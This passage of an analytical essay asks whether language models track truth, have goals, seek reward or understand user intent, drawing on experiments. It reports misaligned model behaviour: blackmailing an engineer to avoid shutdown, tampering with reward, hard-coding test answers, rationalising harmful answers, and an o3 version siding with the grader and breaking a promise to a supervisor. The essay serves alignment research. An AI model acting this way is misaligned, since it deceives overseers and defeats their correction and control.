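Stronger evidence that a model tracks truth would be two internal states that researchers can change separately, one that matches the facts whoever is speaking and one that represents the speaker's view. Changing the first should alter an informed speaker's answers and any that a misinformed speaker still gets right. Changing the second should alter only what that speaker says. The experiment would also need facts that most writers get wrong but that a reader could work out from other evidence in the text.

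In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and applied a truth probe to claims those figures would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether transmits light. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, although the model took on the character's identity 98 per cent of the time. Training that makes a model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28. Playing a character therefore seems to change mainly what the model says, while some other training also changes the internal state that the probe measures.

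In Sturgeon and colleagues' results, the claims that the historical figures would have believed scored 0.43 after training in character, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average falsehood. They may have scored higher because people once asserted them widely, or because they sound more plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

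### Why models guess

Current models often answer questions when they don't know the answer. One way to measure this is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If a model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, gave 45 wrong answers and abstained on 15, its rate of guessing would be 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent.

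A model's wrong guess could have at least three explanations. The model might have a state that marks the wrong answer as true, which would be misrepresentation. It might have no state that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Or it might have a state that makes this distinction but answer anyway, because training rewarded guessing.

The last explanation is easy to derive from a scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A guess with probability $q$ of being right then earns $q - c(1-q)$ on average, so guessing pays whenever

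$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If they lose 4 points, it should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Two models with equally good information about their own accuracy could therefore guess at very different rates. A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model has this information either, since it could simply abstain on nearly everything.

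Evidence from inside models suggests that no single explanation covers every case. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens did track correctness. So the models had information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence reflected something closer to willingness to answer. This fits a habit rewarded in training better than the lack of an internal state that tracks correctness.

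In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' readings sometimes disagreed with the facts, but they helped predict whether a model would later take back an answer. A wrong answer that the probe reads as true may be a misrepresentation, while one that it reads as false looks more like a guess the model made despite having some information against it.

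One could test for a rewarded habit by telling the model that it will now lose points for wrong answers. If it then abstained mainly on the questions it would have got wrong, it must have had some information about which those were. If it abstained equally often on questions it would have got right, it may lack that information or be unable to use it. The test would be less informative about misrepresentation, because a model with a state that marks a wrong answer as true would keep giving that answer whatever the penalty.

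## What follows for claims about a model's goals and its grasp of user intent

A model could represent the facts perfectly and have no goals, because representing facts and having goals involve different kinds of content. A state that marks sentences as true has descriptive content, which is accurate or inaccurate, whereas a goal has directive content, which events satisfy or fail to satisfy. A thermostat has both kinds. If it displays a room temperature of 19 degrees when the room is at 17, that reading is wrong. If someone has set it to 20, the setting isn't wrong, and the heating comes on to make the room match it.

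A system can also seem to have a goal when it only has a habit that was once rewarded. Suppose someone takes the peanut that Dretske's animal learned to find on the right and moves it to the left, in plain view. If the animal still reaches right, it has a habit. An animal with the goal of getting peanuts would use what it sees and reach left. A goal combines with information about means, so behaviour stays directed at the same result when the means change.

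### What makes a state a desire

According to the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that anyone disposed to stutter desires to stutter. A common revision requires a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the thing about, but it still counts some dispositions that aren't desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may find herself serving that way, though she doesn't want to lose the point.

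Millikan and Papineau appeal to functions instead. The player's belief doesn't have the function of causing double faults, so it isn't a desire to double-fault. For Millikan, a directive state represents the result that its consumers have the function of producing in response to it. Papineau likewise says a desire is for a result that it has the function of bringing about, with beliefs supplying the means. Millikan also allows for "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which are descriptive and directive at once. The bee dance is plausibly one, because it describes where the nectar is and has the function of sending other bees there.

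The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan, which concerns imaginary colour-blind animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. Predators hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks it obvious that these kimu want to see red. On Millikan's theory, their states are about places without predators, because the climbing was useful for avoiding predators.

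The reward theory of desire defines desire by its role in learning rather than in action. Dretske proposed that an animal's desires determine which outcomes reinforce its behaviour. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory, in which desiring something means using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. For example, a desire for tea is whatever makes getting tea strengthen the dispositions that led to getting it. Tan supports the theory in *Can machines have desires?* with a study of hospitalised heroin users, who pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless. The dose worked as a reward without giving pleasure, and Tan argues that a learning signal is what all rewards have in common.

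The encyclopedia article points out an odd consequence of the theory, which is that a creature that couldn't move or feel would still have desires if it could represent and learn in the right way. A review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the theory conflates two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person deserves or works for, and it changes later behaviour through conscious expectation, which mere reinforcement doesn't require.

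For a network trained by reinforcement learning, the two approaches lead to different results. Many such systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. After each step the system computes a learning signal,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's predictions before and after the step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the critic predicted 6 and the episode ends with a reward of 10, $\delta$ is 4, and the update makes the actor's last move more probable. Tan argues that such a system can represent things as rewards and can therefore have desires.

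But the reward $r$ usually comes from a program outside the network. If that program counts as part of the system, the system treats whatever the program checks for as a reward. If only the network counts, it may have no representation that plays this role. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies a desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding, which in this kind of network corresponds to the critic. On either version of the theory, when engineers release a model with fixed weights, no learning signal remains for its states to drive. The reward theory therefore seems to imply that the released model has lost its desires, or has them only in the sense that they would return if training resumed. A theory based on functions doesn't imply this, because a state that training reinforced for bringing something about keeps its function afterwards.

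### Reward as a cause of updates

People often describe reinforcement learning as training a system to maximise reward, which suggests that reward is what the trained system is after. In 2022 Alex Turner, who publishes online as TurnTrout, argued against this in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is about algorithms that change the weights roughly as follows when the system has taken action $a$ in situation $s$:

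$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $A$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The reward affects $A$, which only sets the size and direction of the update. A positive $A$ makes the action more likely in similar situations by strengthening the computations that produced it, whatever those computations were about.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. The computations active at that moment are about trash, such as recognising it and grasping it, so the resulting updates strengthen them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but its training has not reinforced plans to get the button pressed, and Turner sees no reason for it to start making them.

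Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, just as natural selection favoured reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training equally favours getting reward, reaching the place and reaching red things.

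This is the problem of rival contents, and reward is one of the rivals. Turner's argument shows that we can't infer that a model aims at reward just because it was trained with reward. That inference resembles concluding that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens. The argument leaves open whether some trained systems do aim at reward. De Font Reaulx describes a related tension in using reinforcement learning to model natural agents, where people expect reward both to supply update signals and to be what the agent is trying to achieve.

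One objection is specific to language models. Turner's robot has no thoughts about reward when training begins, so training can't reinforce them. But a language model's pre-training data includes a lot of text about reward, and some of the model's early attempts at a task may involve reasoning about how to score well. Turner later withdrew this part of the argument for that reason, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

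Another objection is that the update rule doesn't limit what kind of procedure a network can learn. Suppose a network chooses between two levers and receives its recent rewards as input. During training, which lever gives reward changes without warning. The best strategy is to switch after a few failures, and a network that learns this strategy will still follow it after its weights are fixed. Its choices then depend on an internal state that tracks recent reward, although the update rule used reward only to scale the updates.

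Training on many different tasks may also favour aiming at reward. Aiming to put trash away helps in one kind of task, while aiming at reward helps in all of them, so training could strengthen it in every task. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how varied environments could favour such general patterns. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that several different motivations can get the maximum reward. One is aiming at reward. Another is a patchwork of aims and habits, each active only in the situations where it increases reward. A third is some unrelated long-term aim that the system could pursue better if training left it with more influence. Someone who knew only the rewards could not tell which of these motivations a system had.

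Critics often cite reward hacking against Turner, since models do find ways to score well without doing the task. Turner replies that the term covers both finding an unintended way to pass, such as writing the tests' expected answers into the code, and seeking reward for its own sake. A model that sought reward for its own sake would also be willing to alter the reward signal. In one Anthropic experiment that invited such tampering, Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is reasonable evidence against a drive to tamper, but Turner acknowledges that a system that never tampers could still choose its actions because they maximise reward, and that the same action can have different motives.

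### The coin and the wall

The clearest experiment on rival goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started each level on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

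On every training level, then, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They earned different rewards only when the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, though it touched some coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

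Adding even a few situations in which two things differ gives training a way to favour one of them, as with the texts about the island ferry. Agents became much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result: agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

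When training includes no situations that separate two possible goals, something about the network determines which one it learns. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, with rewards that didn't favour colour over shape. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

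An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal and the intended one don't match perfectly in training. In a third game, an agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

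To find out whether such behaviour is goal-directed at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One averages over possible goals $R$, and the other over fixed rules that map situations to moves:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ gives each goal or rule its prior probability. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the place where the goal used to be counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. A policy that had only memorised one route got 0.07. This is a useful way to separate goals from habits, but the result depends on which goals and rules one includes, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for anything larger than a grid.

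The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic rated the position beside the wall more highly. The theories of desire therefore lead to different conclusions about what the agent wants. Under Schroeder's theory, the system seems to want coins if the game's program is part of it. Under Pober's version, which is based on predictions of reward, it seems to want to be at the wall. Under a theory based on dispositions to act, it seems to want to go right.

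The agent may be misrepresenting its goal, or it may have a different one. Misrepresentation would require a false descriptive state, since an unsatisfied goal isn't a false representation. The agent might, for example, aim at the coin but wrongly represent it as being at the right-hand end. That is hard to reconcile with its behaviour, because it ran past coins in front of it, and when it reached the end and found no coin, it carried on through the wall.

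The training history could still support the view that the agent's goal is the coin. Moving right earned a reward only because a coin was there, just as snapping at dark specks fed frogs only because the specks were food. On a theory like Millikan's, the state that drives the agent right plausibly has the function of getting it to coins, and it fails to perform that function in the altered levels. But if the agent were aiming at coins, we would expect it to make detours to reach them, and it doesn't. Pietroski's objection about the kimu is stronger here, because we can move the coin and watch what the agent does. It seems best to say that training reinforced the state because it got the agent to coins, and that the agent now aims to go right, if it aims at anything. A history of reward then explains why a system has its goal, but doesn't always show what the goal is.

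### How trained values carry over

Developers who want a language model to be honest or kind face a similar problem. Any set of examples of good behaviour is consistent with both a general value and a habit that applies only in similar situations.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether it came from pre-training and later training had failed to suppress it. They favoured the second explanation.

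Where the behaviour came from affects which goal we can attribute to the model. If rewards had reinforced blackmail because it kept a model running, there would be some case for a goal of self-preservation. If the behaviour came from pre-training, the updates reinforced it because it helped predict text, including text about machines that resist being switched off. A model might then blackmail the engineer because a machine in such a story would. That would be no less dangerous in practice, but a different change to the prompt might prevent it.

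Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of good responses, which reduced its rate of blackmail on a test only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered the rate to 3 per cent. They then tried examples in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, rather than facing one itself. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens that closely resembled the test. Training on cases like the test improved scores on the test but not on separate audits.

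The advice could not have taught the model a habit of declining to blackmail engineers, because it contained no such scenes. The improvement is therefore good evidence that training strengthened something more general. It could be concern for the people involved, or a representation of how a decent assistant reasons, which the model then imitates. The two would lead to different behavior in situations where decent assistants typically get something wrong.

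Later rewards can also work against a trained value. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. All three had the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One version gave no reasons for the rules, another gave the constitution's own authority as the reason, and the third derived the first four rules from American interests.

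The models adopted the rules and nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. When asked to explain a choice, the model with the second constitution cited that constitution, and the model with the third cited benefits to America.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematical problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 steps. Models trained on a constitution reached 60 per cent in that time, but had almost caught up after 120 steps. The three sets of reasons made little difference. The rule against harm did not account for the delay, since a constitution without that rule slowed the rise about as much.

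The models' written reasoning did differ. The models with a constitution argued before 92 per cent of their harmful answers that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers. If the written reasoning is a fair guide to their internal states, the models still represented the constitution in some way after it had stopped controlling their answers. They had descriptive states about their rules, and new rewards in training had changed what those states led to.

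Some of the constitution training survived reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The models with a constitution cheated on such tasks too, but they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the new training. A patchwork of context-dependent habits and aims fits this pattern better than a single goal, such as always pleasing the grader or always obeying the constitution.

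Khursheed and colleagues' results don't contradict the finding that deliberation helps. *Teaching Claude Why* measures how far good behaviour spreads to new situations when nothing rewards the opposite behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues used a much smaller model and measured how long good behaviour lasts once something does reward the opposite.

### Four things a user's intent could be

Claims that a model understands what a user wants raise both kinds of question, because the model needs a descriptive state to grasp the user's intention and a directive state to serve it. People might also mean several different things by "the user's intention."

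Suppose that someone preparing for a wedding tells a model that each speaker has two minutes. Later she pastes in a speech of 600 words and writes, "Cut this to 100 words." At an ordinary pace, 100 words last less than a minute. The model could respond to any of the following:

- **The literal instruction.** It returns a version of exactly 100 words and adds nothing.
- **What this user wants.** It returns about 260 words, which would fill the two minutes.
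- **What a typical judge would approve.** It returns a livelier speech of about 100 words with some new jokes, because judges who compare speeches tend to pick the more entertaining one.
- **What the developer's specification asks.** Suppose it requires models to check before departing from an explicit request. The model points out the mismatch and asks which length she would like.

Even "what this user wants" is ambiguous. She wants 100 words now, but she would want more if she knew how long they lasted. Dale and Saad (2024) draw the same distinction in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, between people's actual preferences and the preferences they would have with full information.

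On most requests, such as a question about the capital of Australia, all four candidates call for the same answer. Where they differ and judges supply the labels, the updates favour whatever the judges approve. But a model may represent what the user wants in order to earn that approval, just as a human simulator may have to work out what the cameras will show, so researchers have to examine the model itself to find out whether it does.

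A model can have states about its user, such as the hidden assumption about the user's gender that Cooney and colleagues trained into one model. But that doesn't show that the model has any state about what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether a model acts on what an automated grader rewards or on what users prefer. They wrote large collections of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. The styles were interchangeable, like single and double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both ordinary programming tasks.

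Reversing both preferences is essential. In early trials the documents described only one party, and the models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that used the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please users. With the two in conflict, the measure is the difference

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other party's. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. This is the kind of comparison that Williams proposed for capital cities and that the experiments on city coordinates lacked, because it sets two rival explanations against each other.

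The researchers applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training. They paired the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run in each of these pairings. In pairings without the grader, the balance between the two parties changed comparatively little.

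They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, the late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers use a log-odds scale for coding style, which makes changes near 0 and 100 per cent comparable with changes in the middle. On that scale, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

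Of the four candidates, only the approval of a judge fits the results, at least for this version of o3 on tasks like these. The literal request can't explain the difference between the two conditions, because the instruction and the promise were the same in both. The developer's wishes can't explain it either, since the model broke its promise more often when it had learned that the leaders demanded honesty.

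The results are less informative about what an individual user wants, because the "users" in the documents were the worldwide community of people who program with language models, not individuals with particular purposes. The method also had trouble detecting loyalty to users. The researchers checked it on three versions of another model, each trained to please a different party. It correctly identified the versions that served the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training rather than to the method, which is plausible because the model already leaned towards the grader before this training.

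The late version's reasoning also shows that a model can represent its developers' wishes accurately and still act against them. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model wrote that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered what the grader would pass, made the promise and broke it. Better information about what its developers wanted would not have changed its choice.

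These experiments also show that reinforcement learning can strengthen an aim that concerns the grader, which Turner's original example of the trash-collecting robot made seem unlikely. Training that led models to cheat on tests made gpt-oss-120b much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Its average shift toward them rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. The results don't settle whether these models value reward for its own sake. The grader in the documents rewarded finished tasks or a style of code, and a model could care about the grader's approval as a sign of good work.

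Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which probes distinguished training environments that were easy to cheat in from those that weren't. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader in its activations changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. To run a comparable test for users, researchers would look for an internal state that tracks the remark about two minutes in the wedding example, then alter that state while leaving the request for 100 words in place. If the speech grew or shrank to fit the altered time limit, the model would be using information about this user's purpose. To rule out the judge's approval as the explanation, they would need a model trained by judges who never saw the remark.
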